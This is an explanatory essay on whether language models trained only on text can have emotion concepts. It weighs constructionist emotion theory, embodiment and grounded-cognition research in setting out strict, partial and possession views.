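# Do emotion concepts learned only from text count as emotion concepts?

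## Emotion words, bodily feeling and models trained on text

An emotion concept is the knowledge a thinker uses to group episodes under emotions such as anger, fear or sadness, and to draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of sadness can tell that a friend who stops answering messages after a funeral is probably sad rather than angry, guess what might help, and see what the friend's silence shares with a child's crying over a lost toy. Psychologists have mostly studied this knowledge in people, who have bodies and have been sad. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also use the word "sadness" fluently, but they learned it from written text and have no heartbeat or gut to sense. Whether such a model has an emotion concept, part of one, or none depends on what emotion concepts consist of.

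Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, list what an ordinary adult's concept of sadness may include: past bodily sensations (feeling heavy, drained, tired), the sights, smells and sounds of places where the person was sad, and particular losses, such as a death, an insult to self-esteem or a lost job. It also includes the general statement that sadness is about loss, which a culture can teach and experience can add detail to. A model trained on text has its own version of nearly every item on this list.

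| | The adult | The text-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily feeling | Heaviness and tiredness felt on earlier occasions | Sentences in which people report feeling heavy |
| Episodes | Remembered losses, and the sadness of others seen at first hand | Written accounts of other people's losses |
| Surroundings | The hospital corridor, the empty house | Descriptions of corridors and houses |
| General idea | Sadness is about loss | The same idea, in a great many phrasings |

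A language model's training text describes more funerals than any adult will attend, in more countries and centuries. But none of it describes an occasion on which the model itself felt the bodily heaviness of grief.

Interoception is the sensing and representation of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breath and gut. *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* defines it as a moment-to-moment process that is partly below awareness, so a racing pulse can be part of interoception even if the person doesn't notice it. Interoception gives rise to affect, the general feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness (valence) and of activation (arousal). Affect is less specific than emotion, since fear and anger can both feel unpleasant and agitated.

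An instance is a single episode of an emotion, felt in oneself or perceived in another. A widow's sadness one evening is an instance, and so is her son's perception of it. An emotion category is a group of such instances, and an emotion concept is the knowledge a thinker uses to group them. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, complain that researchers use a word like "anger" for both an instance and the category, and they trace this confusion back to William James.

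### The theory of constructed emotion

The theory of constructed emotion gives emotion words a larger role than any other theory does. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett set it out in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016), developing it from her earlier Conceptual Act Theory. Both belong to psychological constructionism, a family of theories that hold that emotions are made of more basic elements, none of them specific to emotion.

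The earlier version has three elements: affect, sensation from the outside world, and concept knowledge. For example, a man might come home a week after his daughter has moved abroad. His limbs feel unpleasantly heavy, and he sees the hook where her coat used to hang. The heaviness by itself could come from flu or a bad night's sleep. But he knows that sadness goes with loss and has felt like this before, and his brain uses that knowledge to make the heaviness meaningful as sadness. Lindquist and colleagues call this process situated conceptualization. They compare its result to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has alone. The process is more or less automatic and probabilistic, weighing the present context against similar past occasions. People also use it to perceive emotion in others. If the daughter sees her father's slack face on a video call, she uses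 her own concept knowledge to perceive him as sad.

The later version starts from prediction. According to Barrett and Lida, the brain is always reassembling pieces of past events that resemble the present one, preparing the body to act on them, and checking the result against incoming signals. All of this serves to regulate the body's use of energy. Affect is no longer a separate ingredient, because valence and arousal are treated as summary features that the brain computes while it makes meaning. The earlier version had three separable elements, so one could imagine a system that had only the concept knowledge. If a concept is a plan for running a body, it is much less clear what a model without a body would have.

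Hoemann and Barrett (2018), in *Concepts dissolve artificial boundaries in the study of emotion and cognition*, use this point to challenge the distinction between an emotion concept and emotional events. The usual view is that the events happen in the world and the concept is a stable representation of them in the head. They argue that the brain builds its concept of fear afresh for each situation, partly by re-enacting the bodily changes of past fear, so there is no stored entry for "fear" separate from the episodes. The question about language models still depends on the usual distinction, because without it one could not ask whether a thinker might have the knowledge but lack the episodes. Whether the distinction holds is part of the dispute among the three views.

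Constructionists do not fully settle where concept knowledge comes from. Lindquist and colleagues describe a combination of learning from other people and personal experience. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a more recent outline of the theory, attributes the knowledge to autobiographical experience, social learning, "or both". Read literally, this allows a person to acquire knowledge of an emotion entirely from others. But it is a passing phrase in a summary, and it refers to people, who have bodies even when they learn from others.

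Words matter so much to this bodily theory because instances of the same emotion vary widely. In *The Conceptual Act Theory*, Barrett treats an emotion like anger as a conceptual category whose instances each fit their own surroundings. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and may even enjoy the anger. Hoemann and Barrett cite a meta-analysis of 202 studies of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates organs such as the heart and gut. It found no pattern that consistently and specifically marked out one emotion. Anger and fear, for instance, both raised heart rate. In *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, Frye and Lindquist describe a similar problem with brain imaging. Two studies used similar methods to find the brain pattern for surprise but identified largely different sets of regions.

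A child can learn what an apple is from how apples look and taste. On the constructionist view, instances of sadness neither look nor feel alike, and the shared word links them. Frye and Lindquist quote the psychologist William Hunt, who wrote in 1941 that the only universal element in emotional situations was people's use of a common term for them. Gendron and Barrett (2018) consider language particularly critical for emotion because instances of emotion vary so much.

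The long-standing rival to this view, basic emotion theory, holds that each emotion is a biological type with a characteristic pattern, and that variation is noise or local custom. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed data from a study that had matched brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. Using fewer assumptions about how the variation was structured, they found large differences between individuals and did not find the original matches. This weakens the original study, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the method of analysis, which is a reason for constructionists to be cautious too. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) proposed reconciling the theories by using basic emotion theory to explain emotions and constructed emotion theory to explain feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues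 (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected this proposal and called the two theories irreconcilable.

### Part of an emotion, or a cause of it

Constructionists say that language has a constitutive role in emotion, which means that it is part of what an emotion is, as chlorine is part of salt. A causal role is weaker. The sun that dries a pan of seawater causes salt to form but is not part of the salt. Language could be a cause of this kind. Learning the word "sad" might help a child notice that certain occasions belong together, and hearing "you must be so sad" might deepen a mood, without the word being part of the sadness.

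The experiments that Lindquist and colleagues review do not settle by themselves which of the two readings is correct. In one, people who had encountered words for fear before listening to unpleasant music later avoided risk more than people who had encountered words for anger or no emotion words. In others, when experimenters temporarily made the meanings of emotion words harder to access, participants saw scowling and frowning faces as merely unpleasant. Herero speakers in Namibia sorted photographs of six facial expressions differently from English speakers, though much as one another did. The two groups also differ in more than vocabulary. Each result shows that words affect what people feel or see, but that would also be true if words were only a strong cause of those feelings and perceptions.

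The converse claim about constitution is the one that matters for language models. Hoemann and Barrett hold that embodiment has a constitutive role in emotion concepts, meaning that past bodily feeling is part of the knowledge itself. If they are right, a model can't get that part from any amount of text. But if felt heaviness only helps people acquire the concept of sadness, a model might acquire the same concept another way, perhaps from a very large body of text.

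### What a model learns from text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers, or vector. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, it predicts each token in real text, and its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a very large number of times.

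A language model learns to use emotion words by predicting text, without being given definitions. It predicts what follows "since the funeral he has felt so" better if it rates "empty" above "purple". Words that occur in similar surroundings call for similar predictions, so training tends to give them similar vectors, and "grief" ends up near "sorrow". The model also adjusts each vector to its context, which lets it treat the "heavy" of mourning differently from the "heavy" of suitcases. The result is a word network, the relations among words that a learner can pick up from how people use them together, and it can be rich. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of broad emotion concepts inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect its behaviour.

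People who had felt heavy wrote that they felt heavy. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that human language already encodes grounded meanings. A symbol is grounded if its connection to what it stands for does not run only through other symbols. A writer's word "heavy" was connected to her limbs in this way before the model received it. The paper therefore treats the origin of a model's emotion representations as ambiguous, since they may only reproduce regularities in how people write about emotion.

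Many current models take images as well as text, which gives them some sensory information about the outside world. They can link "sadness" with photographs of bowed heads and wet faces, but they still have no interoception. A photograph of a weeping man doesn't show how his chest feels to him, and the model has no chest of its own. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that language models could be grounded in affect, as in vision, while emotion is more closely tied to language. If someone builds a model grounded in affect, the comparison with the adult will change. For this question, a text-trained model is one whose knowledge of emotion comes from written text and that has no interoception.

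### Three charges in the word "hollow"

Whether a model has the concept of sadness is a separate question from whether it is sad. A cheerful adult has the concept without being sad, and a two-year-old can be miserable with very little of the concept. Lindquist and colleagues describe two-year-olds who, when asked to put only the faces that match an angry one into a box, also put in sad, disgusted and fearful ones. On the constructionist theory, a person needs the concept of sadness to be sad, and without it feels only misery. The dispute over language models is about the converse, whether one must have been sad at some time to have the concept. Someone could accept the constructionist claim and reject its converse. Likewise, proof that a model had the concept would not show that it felt anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* says that the present evidence concerns emotion concepts,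 not complete artificial emotions.

People who find a chatbot's condolences hollow may mean any of three things. One is that the model has no concept of sadness. On this view, it produces the right sentences without understanding them, and because it has no episodes of sadness to group together, nothing in it functions as that concept. Correct answers won't persuade these critics, who already expect the model to give them.

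Or they may mean that the model has a different concept, one that groups episodes by how people write about them. People write a lot about bereavement and perhaps little about the flat afternoons in the month after it. A concept built from that writing might exclude those afternoons but include a stiff letter of condolence from someone who felt nothing. Evidence can help here, because two distinct concepts should classify some cases differently.

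The mildest objection is that the model's concept of sadness is incomplete, because it includes the link to loss and the contrast with anger but not the feeling of heaviness. If so, we would expect the model to do well where verbal knowledge is enough and worse where a person would rely on remembered feeling.

Three views correspond to these charges, though not one to one. On the strict view, an emotion word constitutes a concept only by binding embodied instances, so a model without such instances has no emotion concept and the harshest charge is correct. On the partial view, the word network is only part of an emotion concept, so the charge of incompleteness is correct. On the possession view, a thinker can fully have an emotion concept without ever having felt the emotion, so missing feeling supports none of the three charges. A model could still lack the concept for other reasons, for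 instance if it drew the wrong inferences about who is sad and why.

None of the three views is based on the objection that a thinker who learns only from text has a different concept, but the objection is a problem for two of them. If remembering a feeling of heaviness helps determine which episodes a person counts as sadness, a thinker without that memory may classify some episodes differently. A defender of the partial view has to explain why this would be an unfinished version of our concept rather than a finished version of another. A defender of the possession view has to show that a thinker who uses the same word, in mostly the same sentences, means the same thing by it.

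## The case that an emotion word with no felt instances behind it is empty

On the strict view, a text-trained model has no emotion concepts at all. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. An emotion concept is a population of embodied instances: episodes that a person has felt or perceived, with their bodily sensations, settings and actions.
2. An emotion word helps to make up the concept by binding those instances together.
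3. A text-trained model has no embodied instances.
4. So its emotion words bind nothing, and it has no emotion concepts.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "It makes sense that you're angry with your brother." A defender of the strict view can agree that the sentence is apt and even helpful. But she objects that the model has no felt experiences for the word "angry" to group together, such as the user's memories of a slammed door at fifteen, a silent Christmas dinner and a hot face this morning.

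The first two premises come from constructionist psychology, but the conclusion does not. Neither Lindquist and colleagues nor Hoemann and Barrett say that a word can belong to a concept only by binding embodied instances. The argument needs that claim, because otherwise a word might belong to the concept in some other way. The strict view is an inference from their texts, though what they write comes close to it.

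### Why a list of features is not enough

Older theories described an emotion concept as a prototype, which is a typical example that people compare new cases with, or as a small theory of why the members of a category belong together. A book could contain either kind of knowledge. Lindquist and colleagues hold instead that thinking about anger partly re-enacts earlier anger, including the tight chest, the urge to shout and the kitchen where a quarrel took place, and a book cannot contain that re-enactment.

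Some evidence from brain imaging fits this account. Thinking about the word "convince" activates regions that deal with other people's minds, and thinking about "arithmetic" activates regions that deal with numbers. Fear engages different regions depending on whether the threat is social or physical. Hoemann and Barrett add that emotion words activate areas that control movement and regulate the body. They also cite experiments in which people became worse at perceiving emotion when researchers inhibited their facial muscles or used magnetic pulses to disrupt brain processes linked to embodiment. These results suggest that people normally draw on the body when they use emotion concepts. But the participants had been using emotion concepts for years, and their perception was only impaired, so the experiments don't show whether someone who couldn't draw on the body would have any concept left.

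The variety of emotional episodes gives the strict view more support. A list of features would do much to teach someone what an apple is, but not what anger is. Lindquist and Gendron (2013), in *What's in a Word?*, give four instances of anger: frowning at a coworker, pouting over a parking ticket, seething silently at an insult and smiling at a misbehaving child. They argue that without the word "anger" these episodes have too little in common to form a category. If they are right, no list of features would let a newcomer tell anger from everything else, and text could not teach the concept if it offered only such lists.

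Besides lists, text contains many examples of people using the word "anger" about parking tickets, insults and misbehaving children. If people's shared use of the word unites the category, a learner who has absorbed that use has learned what unites it. This is awkward for the strict view because the less the instances have in common, the more the community's usage, rather than any one person's feelings, has to settle what counts as anger.

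### What words do for learners who can already see

Lindquist and colleagues call emotion words the "glue" of emotion concepts and also an "essence place-holder", meaning a marker for a shared nature that the learner assumes but cannot observe. The evidence for this role comes mostly from studies of categories other than emotions. Nine-month-old infants are more likely to treat two objects as distinct when they hear two different labels, but two tones, two other sounds or two emotional expressions don't have this effect. Ten-month-old infants who saw cartoon creatures with different tails and heads learned a single category when they heard one label for all of them. Lindquist and colleagues predict that infants use emotion words in the same way, but they note that no one had tested this directly.

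An experiment with adults isolates the binding more clearly. Participants looked at pictures of two chimpanzee expressions, a bared-teeth face and a scream. Some saw only the pictures, while others also learned a nonsense word for each expression. When they all later compared blends of the two faces, only those who had learned the words perceived a boundary between the two expressions. The words had no meanings or links to other words when the experiment began. They helped by tying pictures together, which they could not have done without the pictures.

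Lindquist and colleagues also describe a simulation in which artificial agents learned to name colours. Each agent could detect wavelengths of light and form its own colour categories. When the agents learned alone, they could all tell colours apart but ended up with completely different categories. In the other version, one agent named a colour and a second guessed which colour it meant. A correct guess strengthened the second agent's link between word and category, while a wrong guess weakened it and created a new one. Eventually all the agents had the same categories.

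So perception alone did not give the agents a shared concept of red. But neither version included an agent with the words and no colour sensor, which would be the agent most like a text-trained model.

Research on emotion itself has the same gap. Lindquist and Gendron describe two patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of word meanings. The patients could match photographs of faces that looked alike. When they sorted the photographs freely, they made piles for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces, but none for anger, fear or sadness. Their lifetime of emotional episodes was not enough once they had lost the meanings of the words. This supports the premise about binding and gives reason to think that embodied instances without words fall short of an emotion concept. The strict view needs the converse, that words without embodied instances also fall short,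 and a study of patients who have lost the words cannot establish that.

In Lindquist and Gendron's account, the instances also include other people's faces and situations. An observer can link a colleague's frown with a neighbour's silence under the word "anger" without drawing on any anger of her own. A defender of the strict view can accept this, since a text-trained model hasn't seen the colleague or the neighbour either. But she should then say that the model lacks both felt and perceived instances. The premise about binding doesn't support the stronger claim that the instances must be felt.

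### How a concept prepares the body

The best argument for the strict view comes from the later version of Barrett's theory, which treats a concept as something the brain does for the body. Barrett bases her account of emotion on the brain's structure and function. In the newer picture of the brain, prediction comes first. Barrett and Simmons (2015) reject an older picture, in which events in the world drive the activity of neurons and experience only adjusts the response.

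Hoemann and Barrett use the example of someone who hears a sudden noise while walking home in the dark. Her brain compares the situation with similar earlier ones, including some in which she felt fear. It uses these to predict what she will hear and see, what her heart and lungs will do, and which movements will help. The predictions change how her sensory and motor neurons fire before the next signals arrive.

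These predictions also change the body. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, describe them as controlling the reflexes that regulate bodily states. So when the brain predicts a faster pulse, it also helps cause one. Signals then return from the heart, the skin and the dark street. Signals that match the predictions confirm them, and researchers call the mismatch prediction error. If the error is large, the brain revises its guess. Once the error is small enough, the brain has categorised the episode as fear, and the episode becomes part of the experience it uses to make later predictions.

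Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, captures the logic of the guess:

*P*(fear | signals) = *P*(signals | fear) × *P*(fear) / *P*(signals)

*P*(fear) is the prior probability of fear, which comes from past experience of similar situations. *P*(signals | fear) is the probability of these signals if the person is afraid. With invented numbers, suppose that fear has a prior probability of 0.4 in the dark street, and the only alternative, exertion from walking uphill, has 0.6. A racing pulse with cold hands has a probability of 0.6 under fear and 0.1 under exertion. Multiplying each prior by the matching signal probability gives 0.24 for fear and 0.06 for exertion, so the probability of fear after the signals arrive is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8.

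A text-trained model also makes predictions, and training corrects it when they are wrong. Given a sentence about a dark street and a sudden noise, it will probably rate "pounding" as a likely word after "her heart was". But the next word in the text confirms or corrects that prediction, and no heart beats faster because of it. Hoemann and Barrett say that a concept is a prediction the brain uses to categorise sensations and actions, and that the brain's core task is to keep the body in balance. The concept of fear is useful because it gets a body ready to run before it has to. A concept that predicted no bodily signals would not prepare a body for anything, and no bodily signal could show that it was wrong. A defender of the strict view can compare such a concept to the steering wheel in a toy car, which has the right shape and position but isn't connected to any wheels.

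This argument applies to much more than emotion. Hoemann and Barrett say that *all* concepts involve information about the body in the world. If a concept must help to regulate a body, a text-trained model lacks the concepts of a triangle and a tax return just as much as it lacks the concept of fear. Some people will accept that conclusion, but anyone who thinks the model's knowledge of triangles is better than its knowledge of fear needs a further reason for treating emotion differently.

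Hoemann and Barrett distinguish emotion from thought only by emphasis. People experience an emotion when the brain foregrounds bodily changes, and a thought when it foregrounds mental contents. This explains why the body seems more important to fear than to geometry, but not why lacking a body would eliminate the concept of fear and leave the concept of geometry intact.

Emotion concepts have uses besides regulating the body. A historian who reads a dead queen's letter and recognises that the queen was angry is using the concept of anger to understand someone else. Hoemann and Barrett themselves suggest that emotion concepts might help people in a culture coordinate. On their theory, the historian's brain still re-enacts something bodily as she reads. Her judgement may depend on that re-enactment, but this would have to be shown case by case. Unlike a toy steering wheel, which can't do the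 only thing a steering wheel is for, a concept that regulates no body might still help to sort letters into angry and sad ones.

The argument also uses "concept" in two senses. Its premise uses Hoemann and Barrett's sense, something the brain builds for the occasion, while its conclusion is about a thinker's lasting knowledge. A text-trained model has no pulse, so it doesn't construct predictions about one. To conclude that the model also lacks the lasting knowledge, the strict view must further claim that this knowledge is only the capacity to construct such predictions.

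### Machines without bodies

The safest premise seems to be that a text-trained model has no embodied instances of emotion. It has no interoception and has never been in a room with an angry person. Researchers who study the body make a similar point about current AI systems generally. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that a team led from the University of Southern California argued in the journal *Neuron* that the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment, both to reason better and to be safer. A release from UCLA Health says that a model that handles text, images and video can describe a cup of water but cannot know what thirst feels like. A researcher there says that a person's body registers uncertainty and depletion, and that AI systems "right now have no equivalent".

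"Right now" limits the premise to current systems, and "no equivalent" can be disputed even for those, since some states inside a model might serve some of the functions of bodily states. Someone might also argue that written accounts of episodes count as instances in some sense. Either possibility would weaken the premise, but neither gives the model a felt or perceived episode in the ordinary sense.

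In MIT's *How the Brain Creates Emotions*, a recorded conversation on artificial general intelligence, Barrett discusses building a robot, whether it would love you back, and the need for embodied systems. Her theory supports the claim that a machine would need a body to have emotions, because it holds that concepts make emotions partly out of bodily signals. It doesn't follow that a machine would need a body to have emotion concepts, which is what the strict view claims.

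### Knowledge that children get from other people

Lindquist and colleagues say that past perceptual experiences "help constitute" knowledge of an emotion. This is weaker than the strict view needs, because it leaves room for other constituents. One is the general idea that sadness is about loss, which a culture can teach. A person may also know that fear can involve clowns or global warming without having been frightened by either.

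Hoemann and Barrett go further and say that people inherit concepts through language. A child hears adults use "fear" for both the dark and public speaking, and learns to treat them as alike. She also hears general statements such as "people scream in fear". Once she knows the word, it can remind her of others, such as "anxiety", "tense stomach" and "public speaking". Frye and Lindquist say that the concepts children learn through language "seed" the brain's emotional predictions for the rest of their lives. On this account, people learn some things about emotion through words before that knowledge affects their bodies.

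A girl might hear from her aunt that people get butterflies in the stomach before they go on stage. A year later, waiting to play the violin, she notices a flutter and takes it to be stage fright. If the aunt's remark was already part of her concept of stage fright during that year, she could have part of the concept without binding embodied instances of it.

A defender of the strict view can fairly reply that the girl had a body and had already felt flutters at the dentist's and on the swings, which her brain could combine with her aunt's remark. Lindquist and colleagues describe something similar in younger children. A father sees his daughter throw her food, draws on his own experience of frustration and asks why she is "mad". She may then connect the word with an unpleasant feeling she has at that moment. Later, a child may say she is sad because her brother took her toy, and a parent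 may tell her that she is probably mad. In all these cases, children have feelings that they can organise using what they learn from other people.

This suggests a weaker principle than the strict view. Verbal knowledge may count towards an emotion concept, but only in a thinker who also has some embodied instances. Constructionist texts are compatible with this principle, because everyone they describe has a body. A text-trained model would still have no emotion concept under it.

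Someone who takes this position has to explain why "sadness is about loss" is part of an adult's concept of sadness but not part of any such concept in a model. The constructionists' comparison with table salt could help, since chlorine stored by itself isn't part of any salt. A model's verbal knowledge might likewise be part of an emotion concept only when combined with feeling. But Lindquist and colleagues use the comparison for emotions, and they do not say that concept knowledge is itself a compound that exists only when every ingredient is present. Theories that give words a conceptual role of their own deny that concept knowledge is such a compound.

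### Animals that may have feelings without the concepts

A mouse is in some ways the reverse of a text-trained model, because it has a body and probably feels good or bad, but has no words. *Emotionless animals?* (Birch, 2023) argues that if Barrett's theory is right, mice probably have no emotions. On that theory, a creature without the concept of fear cannot be afraid, and Barrett thinks the concept is so abstract that probably only human brains can manage it. A mouse that freezes when a cat appears might then feel something unpleasant without feeling fear.

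Birch explains what "abstract" means here with examples of fear. A person may run from a bear, hesitate before stepping onto a comedy stage, freeze at the subject line of an email about a job application, or keep reloading the news from a disaster in which a friend may be involved. These cases share almost no sensory features. People group them as fear because they all involve a perceived threat that normally makes someone watchful or ready to escape, and because a community has expectations about the right response. Birch compares this to money. A coin, a paper note, a plastic card and a number on a screen don't look alike, and a child would struggle to learn that they are all money if no one used the word.

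On Birch's reading, Barrett does not think that emotion strictly requires language, only that words make these abstract patterns much easier to learn. The strict argument assumes more than this, because it treats the word as constitutive rather than as an aid to learning. If Birch is right, defenders of the strict argument would do better to drop the claim about words and argue that the model has no concept because it has no instances.

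The comparison with money creates a larger difficulty for them, because few people would say that someone must have a special bodily feeling of money to have the concept of money. If fear is a pattern in threats, responses and social expectations, then the mouse lacks what a text-trained model has met most often, since novels, advice columns and court reports are full of it. Birch says that acquiring such a concept also takes membership of a social group whose life is governed by norms, which is a different requirement from having felt fear. A text-trained model may not meet it, since reading about a group's norms may not be enough to belong to the group.

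Barrett avoids the conclusion about animals by saying that a mouse's fear is real for human observers, though not necessarily for the mouse. Birch replies that fear involves an experience for whoever has it. If human interpretation gives the mouse no such experience, the mouse isn't afraid. If it does, the mouse's experience depends on what happens in other creatures' minds, and nobody believes that about human fear.

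Whether a thinker can group episodes and draw inferences from them is a fact about that thinker, regardless of how readers interpret its sentences. So it is also a mistake to say that a chatbot's concept of sadness is real for its users but not for the model.

Birch prefers to amend the theory. On his "grounded" version, emotion concepts still shape what a creature feels, but they pick out real similarities in its neurobiology. A single emotion may have many such similarities, so that fear involves any one of several circuits. He compares emotions to smells. Different blends of molecules can all smell of citrus, and a trained perfumer experiences them differently from a beginner, but the word "citrus" still corresponds to something in the nose. Many animals can learn to categorise smells, and Birch thinks that many could also learn to categorise their bodily states, though perhaps into different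 categories from ours.

His subject is animals, but the amendment fairly clearly implies that, for a system with only words, "fear" would be like the word "citrus" in a perfume catalogue read by someone who had never smelled anything. The reader could learn that citrus scents are fresh, that people wear them in summer and that bergamot is one of them, but she could not recognise citrus by its smell. On the grounded version, the concept starts with that kind of recognition. Allowing several groundings for each emotion wouldn't help the system, because all of them are in a nervous system and it has none of them.

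So the amendment that allows for animal emotions supports the strict view more firmly than Barrett's own theory does. But it also weakens the view's constructionist basis, because the word is no longer all that the episodes have in common. There is little evidence for the amendment, and the meta-analysis of bodily responses that Hoemann and Barrett cite does not support it. Birch accepts that no one has yet identified the similarities he proposes, for instance by brain imaging, and he expects them to be hard to find from the outside. He suggests them because the current evidence does not rule them out and they would explain how a mouse could be afraid.

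## The case that relations among words are a real but partial ingredient

The reader of the perfume catalogue has never smelled citrus, but what she has read would help her choose a present for someone who likes light summer scents. If she gained a sense of smell, this knowledge would still be useful, and smelling orange peel would add to it. On the partial view, a text-trained model's knowledge of sadness is likewise a real part of the concept, but the remembered feeling is missing.

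The view draws on theories about human concepts in general. Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018) describe a family of theories in which people represent every concept both in language and through the senses and movement. Concepts differ in how much they rely on each, so "lemon" might rely more on taste and colour, and "democracy" more on words. The family includes theories by Lawrence Barsalou, Gabriella Vigliocco, Anna Borghi and their colleagues. The theories disagree about how much words can contribute without the senses.

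### Fast words and slow simulations

The sensory half of these theories works by simulation, a partial re-enactment of earlier perception, action and feeling. Barsalou (2015) says, for example, that when people think about the colour of something that isn't in front of them, they simulate the colour in the visual system.

Barsalou and colleagues set out their two-system theory, Language and Situated Simulation, in *Language and simulation in conceptual processing* (2008). In *fMRI evidence for word association and situated simulation in conceptual processing*, Simmons, Hamann and colleagues describe how a word first activates other words and then, more slowly, a simulation of what it means. "Lemon" might bring "sour" to mind before any image of a lemon on a kitchen table. How much people use each system depends on the task. They can rely on the words to judge whether "lemon" and "sour" go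 together, but they probably need to picture a lemon to judge whether it would fit through a letterbox.

The theory treats both systems as sources of knowledge, but not as equally important ones. Borghi (2020), in *A Future of Words*, quotes Barsalou and colleagues as calling simulations "deep" and linguistic representations "more superficial". She also says that in their theory words serve mainly as pointers to conceptual content. If so, a text-trained model has the quick associations that come first when people think about sadness, but not the simulation that usually follows. A defender of the strict view could go further and say that a pointer to content the model lacks is not part of a concept.

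Other researchers give words a larger role. On what Borghi calls the linguistic shortcut view, people store both kinds of information in long-term memory, but they can often use a concept without simulating anything. An adult who says that "sad" is the opposite of "happy" probably doesn't feel any heavier while saying it. In such a task, the words themselves seem to be the knowledge she uses, rather than pointers to it.

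### Emotion on the side of experience

In *Toward a theory of semantic representation*, Vigliocco, Meteyard and colleagues (2009) divide the information people use to learn word meanings into two types. Language-based information comes from the contexts in which words appear. Experiential information comes from dealing with the outside world and from a person's own inner states, particularly emotions. They expect sensory and motor information to matter more for concrete words, and both affective and linguistic information to matter more for abstract ones.

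A text-trained model gets only the language-based type of information, so it would lack part of the meaning of many words besides "sadness". Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues reject the older assumption that abstract words rest on linguistic information alone, which would have meant that text supplies the kind of information a model needs to learn them. If people understand "justice" partly through remembered indignation, a model's concept of justice is incomplete too.

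Borghi describes a statistical model that Andrews and colleagues trained on both types of data, using text and lists of features that people had given for various things. It represented words more richly than a model trained on either source alone. The two sources were also correlated, so each carried some information about the other. This helps to explain why people can learn so much from text about things they have never sensed. People who write about lemons tend to mention sourness because they have tasted it. But the text did not contain everything in the feature lists, since adding the lists improved the model. The lists were also made of words, so the comparison does not directly test what feeling contributes.

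### Words as social tools

Borghi and Ferdinand Binkofski are the main developers of the theory Words As social Tools. It starts from the fact that an abstract word such as "freedom" has no single kind of object to point to. Borghi, Barca and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concepts, language and sociality*, suggest that children and adults therefore rely more on other people to learn such words. People also keep relying on others afterwards. When they notice that they are unsure what "justice" covers, they may search for the meaning in inner speech or prepare to ask someone who knows better.

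In one experiment that Borghi reports, participants classified words as concrete or abstract while either repeating a syllable, which interferes with inner speech, or handling a soft ball. Repeating the syllable slowed them more than handling the ball did for abstract words, but not for concrete ones. This suggests that people use language when they think about abstract words, as well as when they first learn them.

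This theory gives language perhaps the largest role of any in the family, but it may favour a text-trained model less when the concepts are emotions. Borghi expects language to matter most for concepts such as "belief" and "philosophy", and less for emotion concepts, which she calls more "embodied". In another experiment, participants rated how difficult words were while doing a second task. When that task was to monitor their own heartbeat, they rated abstract words as harder, and emotion words especially so. The task probably occupied the interoception they would otherwise have used to understand the words. The ratings show only how difficult the words felt, however, so participants may still have understood them correctly.

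In the theory, linguistic experience also includes more than the text a model is trained on. A child who asks her mother whether she is jealous or just cross takes part in a conversation that changes what both of them do next. The model's training text may include many such conversations, but the model only predicts their words.

### Symbol ungrounding

The philosopher Guy Dove argues that the success of language models shows how rich a source of meaning language is. He reverses the usual question of how symbols connect with the world and asks how people whose concepts start from the senses can think about what they have never sensed, a problem he calls "symbol ungrounding". In his view, human knowledge of meaning is partly grounded in the senses and partly dependent on language, and the linguistic part lets people think in a valuable way that is not grounded. A historian, for example, can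 reason about the grief of a people whose gods and funerals she has never seen.

But Dove adds the condition that language does this "in the context of an embodied mind", where it extends what someone can already sense and feel. A language model has no such mind. His account is good evidence that the word network is a real ingredient of human concepts, but it doesn't settle whether that network is enough for a concept on its own.

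Borghi and Zarcone doubt that the linguistic part of human concepts is ungrounded. In *Grounding Abstractness* (2016), they object to Dove's idea that language creates a "dis-embodied" system, because they found that abstract words engage the movements of the mouth. *Minds in movement* more broadly describes speech as one of the most complex movement systems in nature, which people learn through long physical practice. If those movements are part of the human word network, a model's network is not quite the same ingredient. However, a deaf signer and a hearing speaker can both link grief with loss even though they make different movements, so the links themselves seem not to depend on any particular way of producing the words.

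### What episodes of anger have in common

Another argument for the partial view is specific to emotion. Hoemann, Xu and Barrett argue in *Emotion Words, Emotion Concepts, and Emotional Development in Children* (2019) that the instances of an emotion share a function rather than a bodily pattern. The function is a goal the person is trying to meet in a particular situation.

Hoemann and colleagues give the example of a small child learning "anger". She cries when another child takes her toy, and on a different day she swats the other child. She spits out her food, tips a bowl onto the floor, and stiffens when someone picks her up for bed in the middle of a game. Her face, movements and bodily sensations differ each time, but she is always trying to remove an obstacle that someone else has put in her way. Now and then she hears a parent say "angry". The researchers think that hearing the word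 repeatedly encourages her to look for what the events have in common, and that she finds the shared goal.

They base this hypothesis mostly on studies of objects. In one type of study, an experimenter shows infants an object that turns out to rattle, and tells some of them that it is a "blork". Infants who heard the name group rattling objects together even when they look different, while infants who heard no name do so only when the objects look alike. Hoemann and colleagues add that a child may be able to learn an abstract concept just by observing other people use a word in different situations, though very young infants may also need to see that the speaker means to name something.

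If a goal unites the episodes of anger, text can convey much of what they have in common, because people who write about anger usually explain who did what to whom. A reader of "He put his name on her report, and she went straight to the director" learns what was in the woman's way and who put it there, though the sentence doesn't describe her bodily feelings. If a shared bodily feeling united the episodes instead, a learner without a body would miss what they have in common.

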